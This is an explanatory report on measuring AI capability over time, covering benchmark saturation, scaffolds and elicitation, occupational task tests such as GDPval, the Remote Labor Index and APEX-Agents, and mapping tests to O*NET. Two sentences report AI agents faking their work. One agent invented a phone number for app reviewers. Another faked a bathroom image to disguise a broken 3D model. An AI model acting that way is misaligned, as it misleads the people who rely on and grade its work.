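# Combining tests of AI on occupational tasks with other measures to track AI capability over time

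## What it means to track AI capability, and why one test is not enough

Tracking AI capability means measuring what AI systems can do, comparing them with one another and following how the results change over the years. AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent research groups all do this, and most of their evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to many AI models to compare them. MMLU, for example, is a long multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. General-purpose models do far more than any one exam can cover, so evaluators combine benchmarks with other evidence, such as tests on tasks from real occupations and observations of AI in use.

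The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance. For example, if a model correctly answers 43 of 50 tax questions within a time limit, an evaluator infers how well it could answer similar questions. Testing the model under different conditions can lead to a different inference.

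A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on assistant tasks that call for web browsing and reading files. Each model ran in three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a version that wrote a plan first, and a version that split the job between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while that of GPT-5.5 differed by 6. The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference. Even 14 points is large compared with the gaps between leading models. On some professional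 benchmarks, as little as 3 points separate the top 15, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through tools, prompts, time and software. Starace cites a case where Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a software-repair benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task, or that evaluators put too little effort into elicitation.

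### Three questions, three measures

Someone who asks how capable AI is may want to know which model is better, how the best model compares with people, or how fast the best models are improving. A measure suited to one of these questions can be useless for another.

To tell which model is better, an evaluator only needs to test them on the same tasks under the same conditions and find a difference in scores too large to be chance. The Arena leaderboard relies entirely on comparisons. People vote between two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI, the top four companies had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481 in March 2026. Under the usual chess formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth place means that voters prefer the leader's answer only about 53% of the time.

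Rankings can hold up better than scores when the method changes. Starace cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores became harder to predict while the order of the models held steady. But a model can rank first and still be bad at the work, and the lead seldom lasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a composite index, which combines the results of several tests into one number. GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year from March 2023, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no model since has led for as long.

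Comparing AI with people takes more work, because people have to do the same tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. The gap between AI and people also varies widely by task. Stanford HAI puts the best models within 6 percentage points of human performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. On ClockBench, the top model read 50.6% of analog clocks correctly, against 90.1% for people, even though a Google model had already reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A claim of "human level" therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies which tasks and which people were compared.

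The comparison also depends on whether the evaluator cares about the typical attempt or the best one. An employer mostly needs to know about the typical attempt, while a government watching for dangerous abilities needs to know about the best one, because what agents can do only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

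The speed of improvement is harder still to measure, because it requires results from several years on a scale where equal steps represent equal progress. Rises from 40% to 44% and from 86% to 90% on an exam are both four percentage points, but they may not represent the same amount of progress. Neither a leaderboard of current models nor a single comparison with people solves this problem.

### The kinds of indicator

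An occupational task test is a benchmark whose tasks come from, or imitate, work that people do for pay. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for instance, draws on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Builders of such tests can start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists occupations and the tasks, activities and skills each involves. It contains more than 19,000 task statements and full data on 923 occupations, according to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*. An evaluator can compare a test for accountants with the database's list of what accountants do to see what the test is missing. This comparison checks content validity, which is how well the tasks in a test represent the work or ability that its builders want to measure. A test for accountants that asked only about tax rules would fail this check.

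Occupational tests come closer than other benchmarks to measuring what employers care about, but they still test tasks in isolation from the rest of the job. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and require dealing with people, that the goal may shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

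Many models have results on academic and coding benchmarks because these tests are cheap to run and a computer can check most of the answers. Their weakness is that they differ from real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Benchmarks can also cover some capabilities much more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

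A test score may also have poor predictive validity, meaning that it doesn't predict performance outside the test well. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good score would not predict how it handles large numbers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores can be too high because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to go into a benchmark, or too low because a website's CAPTCHA stops an agent that could do the job.

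Human-time measures rank tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. The results are in minutes and hours, which anyone can understand, and the same scale works for very weak and very strong models. But paying skilled people to do the tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at $50 an hour, assuming a programmer with a month to spare could be found.

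Records of AI at work include surveys, usage data and close observation of single projects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) draws on the group's own polling, which found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Exam scores don't measure this aspect of adoption. Kapoor and colleagues observed a single project closely, having an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials, but it also made up a phone number for the reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, including $25 for development. Studies like this show what an agent can do in good conditions and how it goes wrong, but they can't rank models, because with so few runs, luck in a single run can outweigh the difference between two agents.

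Finally, expert judgement can draw on every kind of evidence, including evidence that nobody has turned into a score. Bengio and colleagues list things that most experts agree AI can and cannot do, and they include carrying out multi-day projects independently among the things it cannot do. Such lists soon go out of date. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes models rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines from its documentation and from trial runs of the original. He guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks, though he calls this extremely speculative. Bengio and colleagues describe the existing reviews, including their own, as static snapshots of a fast-moving field.

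### Why a single benchmark cannot give a long series

MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Lee reports that when the benchmark came out in 2020, the best model was GPT-3, which scored 43.9%, where guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o got 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their results.

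MMLU scores rose only 3.8 points in the two years after 2023, which on its own would suggest that AI progress had nearly stopped. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose far faster over roughly the same period. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 2 (July 2023) scored 35%, Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) 47%, o1-mini (September 2024) 60% and Grok 4 (July 2025) 87%. Neither test alone measures the speed of AI progress, because scores on each depend heavily on how hard the questions were for the models of the day.

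GPQA then became saturated as well. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says this happened in the winter of 2025, two years after its creation, and cites GPQA as an example of a benchmark that lasted. His colleague Anson Ho says most benchmarks last months, and the really good ones last a year or two.

The decline starts well before the top score reaches the ceiling. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes it to the mix of easy and hard questions in any test. As models improve, they all get the easy questions right, so a shrinking share of the test helps distinguish between them. If every leading model gets the same 900 questions right in an exam of 1,000, only the other 100 are useful for comparing them.

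Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and called the result *R*. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated. Benchmarks with secret questions were not visibly less saturated than the others, but there were only four of them.

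The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the uncertainty as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the top five models score between 87% and 90%, their rule treats it as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.92, which is "very high". Counting all 400 questions would give 0.17, which is "low". When they counted every question in a sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. So the study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that about half are saturated.

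A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish weaker models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was much better. A benchmark hard enough to separate current models therefore cannot track progress among models from several years ago, so its useful data start late. Older, easier tests have the opposite problem, since o1 and o3 would both be likely to get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande.

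Most models have not been run on most tests, and two models with no test in common cannot be compared directly. Ho and colleagues assembled 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even after they dropped every model with three or fewer results.

A saturated test can no longer track further improvement, but it still has some value. Burnham argues in the Epoch AI discussion that even a benchmark that models ace on the day it is released is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Akhtar and colleagues add that if the test was sound, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task.

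Combining tests avoids much of this problem, since an easy benchmark can cover the early years and a hard one the later years. But the evaluator has to choose tests of occupational tasks, work out what their scores mean, and decide which work counts and how much weight to give each test. They then have to put the results on a common scale, using either a statistical model or the time the tasks take people, and choose between a single score and a profile of abilities. They can then estimate the rate of progress and test whether it has changed. Finally, they need to check the combined measure against real work before stating a level of capability.

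## Choosing tests of occupational tasks and reading their scores

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. All three test AI on paid digital work, and the leading models were from the same generation. GPT-5.2 Pro led on GDPval, and Claude Opus 4.6 led on the other two. The table draws on *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review of the three tests for Epoch AI.

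| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
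| Grading | Experts compare AI and human output | Experts compare AI and human output | An AI judge applies a rubric |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The three scores average 36%, but this average has no clear meaning because each score measures something different. An evaluator needs to know what each score measures before combining such tests.

### GDPval and the win-or-tie rate

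To choose GDPval's occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by each task's relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own past work, and each task went through about five human reviews.

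The model receives a request, often with reference files, and has to produce the finished work. In one task, it plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following World Health Organization standards that it must find online. An expert in the occupation then compares the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. For the main results, each model attempted all 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

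Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the first results, from 2025. Graders judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. Mercor's GDPval leaderboard has since listed a top score of 79.9% on the public tasks, but Mercor does not state there who or what graded the work.

When ties are included, the point where AI matches professionals is somewhat higher than the 50% people often use. If two equally good professionals competed and 14% of comparisons were ties, each would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Counting ties can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a win-or-tie rate of 71%, 3 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, but it won 50% of comparisons, 10 points fewer than Pro. Brand and Burnham still consider the win-or-tie rate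 more informative, since some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work.

A win-or-tie rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the deliverables that had lost for GPT-5. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or an insulted customer. In 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred the AI's work. In the remaining half or so, the AI's work was usable but the human's was stronger.

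Nor does the rate translate directly into time saved. On the public tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's work took 109. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person. But suppose a professional has the model try once, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is then

*model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.*

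At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this comes to 1.12 times the speed of working without AI. A win rate of 74%, with the other figures unchanged, gives about 1.8 times. The calculation leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### GDPval-AA

Expert grading is expensive, so many of the GDPval results in circulation come from a different test, GDPval-AA, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It uses only the 220 public tasks. Models work in the same scaffold, with a command line and web browsing, and AI judges compare one model's output with another's. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company uses a panel of judges and reports GDPval-AA separately from its main composite index.

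These comparisons include no human work, so GDPval-AA can't produce a win-or-tie rate against professionals. It produces chess-style Elo ratings like those on the Arena leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three could easily be chance. The company sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the usual chess formula, Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points means that the judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

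The ratings aren't comparable over time either. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 was the first leader, with a rating of 1428, when Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. Artificial Analysis moved the whole scale in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The difference between 1428 and 1866 therefore doesn't measure progress.

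A newer model can also score lower. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies it would win about 44% of comparisons with it. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for two Claude models. It may have put less work into each task, in which case the rating understates what it could do.

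### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They advertised for samples of past projects on the freelance platform Upwork, hired 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects. The final set has 240 projects, a few of which came from outside Upwork. Freelancers received an average of $41 per project for the samples, while the average price of the original work was about $633.

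The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. For example, it might receive photographs of a pair of earbuds and have to deliver a 3D model and five product animations, work that reportedly took the freelancer 60 hours. Half of the projects took people less than 11.5 hours, but a minority of very long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours.

Three graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's as a "reasonable client" would, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a client would accept it. It is therefore a kind of win-or-tie rate that also requires the work to be acceptable.

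Manus, the best agent in the first results, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The February 2026 record of 4.17% was 10 projects. With so few successes, chance affects the rate a lot. The 95% confidence interval around 10 out of 240 runs from roughly 2% to 8%, but Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no intervals. To detect progress when automation rates are near zero, Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare agents with each other and computed Elo ratings with the human fixed at 1,000. Manus got 509, and newer models generally rated higher than older ones even when almost all of their work was unacceptable.

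Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The 16.1% figure matches 35 successes in those 218 projects, and 15.8% matches 38 in the full 240.

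### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts, invented the projects for *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) instead of collecting old ones. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out a client project for 5 to 10 days, sending emails and producing spreadsheets, reports and slides. Each project produced a "world" with an average of 166 files. The experts wrote between 8 and 20 tasks for each of the 33 worlds.

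The agent gets a short prompt and access to the whole world, including files irrelevant to the task. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains an unrelated client's documents and other countries' privacy laws. The agent only has to reply with a message in 422 of the 480 tasks, and must create or edit a file in the other 58.

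Each task has a rubric of 1 to 10 criteria, about 4 on average, and an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Vidgen and colleagues ranked models by Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt meets every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0%. They also gave each model eight attempts at every task. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of tasks, while no model succeeded all eight times on more than 13.4%. Unlike most occupational tests, the benchmark therefore has separate figures for the best attempt and for reliability.

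More recent scores can't be compared directly with the 30% from February 2026. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports 67.9% in law and 67.3% in consulting for GPT-6 Astra, and 55.7% in banking for Claude Fable 5.1. But Mercor now ranks models by mean score, the average share of criteria met, which gives credit for partly finished work. Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5% when its Pass@1 was 24.0%. The 30% also covers all three jobs, while the 67.9% is for law alone.

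### Why the February scores were so far apart

Task length alone does not explain the gap, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The relationship between task length and success also differs between tests. On GDPval, win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time people had needed. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

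The times are also rough, since professionals reported or estimated most of them. When Mercor had new experts do 96 of its tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70.

The kind of output also explains part of the RLI's low score. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection and found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Problems included an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house that changed appearance between views. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data visualisation. Many of the projects require an agent to look at or listen to its own work and fix it, and the models of the time were bad at this.

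The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that PDF, Excel and "other" formats made up over 80% of GDPval's deliverables, and that Claude had an advantage on these formats but not on plain text. Formatting may explain part of this advantage, since Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the appearance of documents and slides. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides, so the format may not be the cause.

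Grading differences explain part of the gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents scores. On GDPval, work equal to the professional's would score somewhere above 50%. On APEX-Agents, the experts' own reference answers score 100%, because the experts checked the rubrics against them. APEX-Agents also grades each task as all-or-nothing, so an answer with three correct findings out of four fails. But giving partial credit raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by only 15.5 points, so this strictness alone can't explain the gap.

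Mercor also selected for difficulty. While writing tasks, the experts could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. This selection may also have affected the ranking. The three models the experts used all scored about 18%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they didn't use, scored 23% and 24%. GPT-5.2 would be expected to beat the older GPT-5, but it is odd that Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Selection is one possible reason, and another is that Flash used about eight times as many tokens.

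*BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival benchmark for investment banking, criticises APEX-Agents' banking tasks as too small. They take 1.36 hours on average, only 17% require a file and most have fewer than three criteria. The paper also objects that neither GDPval nor APEX-Agents documents how a survey of professionals led to a representative set of tasks. Mercor did survey 227 professionals, but the APEX-Agents tasks only loosely match the results. Bankers said they spent 13.6% of their core working time on research, while only 3 of the 160 banking tasks fall under market or sector research. Almost all of the others involve valuation or financial modelling.

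Finally, a better set-up could have raised some of the models' scores. The first RLI evaluations gave agents one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop they used, and agents that needed video had to use a separate video model that garbled text. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 4% even after the builders had corrected the time limit and added software.

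Brand and Burnham suspected that the APEX-Agents scaffold was lowering models' scores. Its 79 tools mostly wrap standard Python libraries that models already know how to use, and the agent has to manage the tools itself. They expected a plain coding scaffold to do better. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) later tested something close to this by comparing a set of specialised tools with a bare command line on all 480 tasks. The command line raised the mean score by 7.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 4.8 points for GPT-5.5, and it used fewer tokens. These gains are real but small compared with the 44-point gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents.

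None of these experiments isolates the causes. The RLI score was most likely low mainly because of the kind of work. Scores on APEX-Agents were most likely lower than on GDPval mainly because APEX-Agents has a stricter pass mark and a harder selection of tasks. Neither gap is good evidence about how capability changes with task length.

### Checks before a score enters a combined measure

Graders' verdicts are of little use unless the graders agree with each other. On GDPval, human experts agreed 71% of the time. Agreement on the RLI was 94.4%, but that could be largely chance, because nearly all of the work in the first evaluation was unacceptable. Two graders who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and the graders, who took 11.4 minutes per project on average,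 may then need longer.

AI judges need to be checked against human graders, including on recent models. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the RLI and tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders scored them at 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the malformed 3D model. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. These results support using AI judges for rankings, as GDPval-AA does, but not for claims about how much work AI can do.

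Mercor's judge has an easier task because it checks specific facts. It agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the top model on the leaderboard, but when grading its own answers it wrongly passed only 1 of 84 criteria. This is reassuring, though the sample is small.

The evaluator should record the scaffold, time limit and budget along with each score. The RLI results of July 2026 came from a much more generous set-up than earlier ones, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, the companies' own coding agents, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted it or the money ran out. The older models' scores come from older set-ups, so the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better elicitation. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is clearer evidence of progress because both had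 the new set-up, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, to allow for its higher prices.

Ignoring such details can hide progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents in February. In the experiment by Mak and colleagues, the newer Opus 4.8 passed 30.0% of tasks with the command line and 24.2% with specialised tools. The experiment used default reasoning settings and a version of the benchmark without its financial-data services, so its results belong in a separate series from Mercor's. Artificial Analysis runs 452 of the 480 tasks, so its scores should also be kept separate from Mercor's.

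Web access can make a test easier as it ages. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested later can look up what happened. Hindsight on these tasks can add at most about 5 points to a score, but that is more than the gap between some leading models. Web pages also disappear, which had affected two of GDPval's public tasks by February 2026. APEX-Agents avoids both problems by turning web search off, which makes the test somewhat less realistic. The RLI allows browsing but blocks sites where the original work might appear.

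All three tests give the AI one fixed prompt and grade its output, without the questions, feedback and shifting goals of real work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, in particular because it struggled to work out the context. Scores on fully specified tasks therefore likely overestimate performance on vague ones. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the relevant information in cluttered file systems, but it still can't ask anyone for clarification.

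Evaluators should consider who benefits from a test's results. OpenAI built GDPval and uses it to evaluate models it sells, though a competitor's model came first in the original results. Mercor licenses datasets of more than 50,000 tasks, so it benefits from benchmarks that reveal weaknesses its customers will pay to fix. These interests don't justify discarding the scores, but independent replications deserve extra weight. Evaluators should also check whether developers could have trained on the test. In the RLI, 230 of the 240 projects are private. Vidgen and colleagues released all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their answers, but Mercor's website describes the dataset as open in one place and the full task set as private in another.

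### Delegating tasks or automating jobs

The Center for AI Safety presents the RLI's trend as direct evidence of how fast remote work is being automated. Brand and Burnham are more cautious about all three tests. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but they think even a saturated test would show only that AI can carry out well-defined, isolated tasks, not that it can replace someone in a job. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents.

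Mercor's own survey supports their view. The professionals it surveyed spent only 47% of their time on core activities, and most of the rest on meetings, communication, administration and learning. The benchmark draws its tasks from the core activities, and leaves out some of that work too, such as managing stakeholders and advising customers in person.

The argument is weaker for freelancers. A freelance project often arrives as a brief and a folder of files, so an agent that could complete nearly all of the RLI's projects could do much of what clients pay freelancers for. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or interaction with the client, and they acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

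## Deciding which work counts and how much each test weighs

Before averaging the results of several tests, an evaluator has to determine which kinds of work the tests represent and how much each kind should count. O*NET is a natural place to start because it describes all US occupations in the same terms.

### Mapping test items to O*NET

O*NET groups occupations into job families. Accountants, for example, belong to the business and financial operations family, and one of their tasks is to prepare adjusting journal entries. The database also describes 41 general work activities, such as getting information or working with computers, which occur in many occupations. An evaluator can map test items to job families, occupations, tasks or activities.

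Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. They gave GPT-5 the text of a task along with O*NET's categories and asked it to name every category that the task involved. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks and stopped once new batches added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks. They then calculated

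*coverage = categories with at least one mapped task ÷ all categories.*

The mapping seems fairly reliable. GPT-5 found a valid job family for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid work activity for 95.5%. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed with roughly nine in ten of its choices, though they don't do the jobs themselves. Most disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

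In the study, 77.1% of tasks belonged to more than one job family. This overlap matters once an evaluator assigns weights, because a task that counts fully in two families counts twice in the combined score. Giving each family half of the task avoids this but assumes that the two halves matter equally.

Mapping also shows only that an item is related to a kind of work. Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks simplify the work they imitate, and 27% of the tasks involved just one work activity. Lawyers do many activities at once, so a set of single-activity items could cover most of what they do without resembling their actual work.

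### How much work the tests cover

GDPval covered 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%), and all 43 benchmarks together covered 13 (56.5%). One summary of the study, *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, incorrectly describes these percentages as shares of work activities. GDPval covered 58.5% of the 41 work activities, and all the benchmarks together covered 85.4%.

These percentages can overstate how broad a test is, because a single item is enough to cover a category. For example, GAIA, the set of web-browsing and file-reading tasks for general assistants, covers the same number of job families as GDPval. The 21.7% figure for the Remote Labor Index instead understates its coverage, because it is based on only 9 of the 240 projects, and nearly all the others are private.

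The number of items in each category is more informative. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports 8,622 items in computing and mathematical occupations. Of the 19,179 items that Wang and colleagues counted, only 1.4%, or about 270, were in management, although they classify 88% of management work as digital. Legal work had 0.3% of the items, although 70% of it is digital. The items are concentrated in two work activities, getting information and working with computers, and few involve dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues think this is because benchmark builders favour work where the instructions are easy to write and the results are easy to check.

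Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies a similar but stricter method to 29 benchmarks. It counts an O*NET task as covered only if a language model matched it to at least five test items. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and only 208 of 923 occupations have any covered tasks. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education.

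Mercor reports much lower benchmark coverage than Wang and colleagues, but much of the difference may come from the level of detail at which coverage is measured. In Mercor's data, benchmarks cover 5% of tasks and 23% of occupations, but 73% of job families (16 of 22) contain at least one covered occupation. A claim that benchmarks cover half of all work therefore means little unless it specifies the level and how many test items are required for work to count as covered.

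Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, based on its map and a language model's estimates of how workers divide their time. The remaining 10% of hours is about twice the share of tasks covered, so the covered tasks must take longer than average or belong to larger occupations. Mercor found that coverage was more likely in occupations with a larger wage bill (the total pay of everyone in the occupation). For example, lawyers' tasks are well covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost no coverage despite being similarly exposed to AI.

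The 90% figure is probably too high. Mercor acknowledges that its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family and left out saturated ones, so some work that models already do well may appear untested. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps because it builds benchmarks with businesses. But Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that tests concentrate on computing, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

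O*NET also has gaps. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. A benchmark that covered every O*NET task would therefore still leave out part of these jobs. The interviews also missed tasks, matching only 75% of those O*NET lists, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). For AI research, *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a more detailed task list than O*NET's.

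### Weights and the questions they answer

Once an evaluator has a score for each kind of work, the usual way to combine the scores is a weighted mean:

*S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)*

Here *s* is the score on one kind of work and *w* is its weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The combined score measures something different for each set of relative weights.

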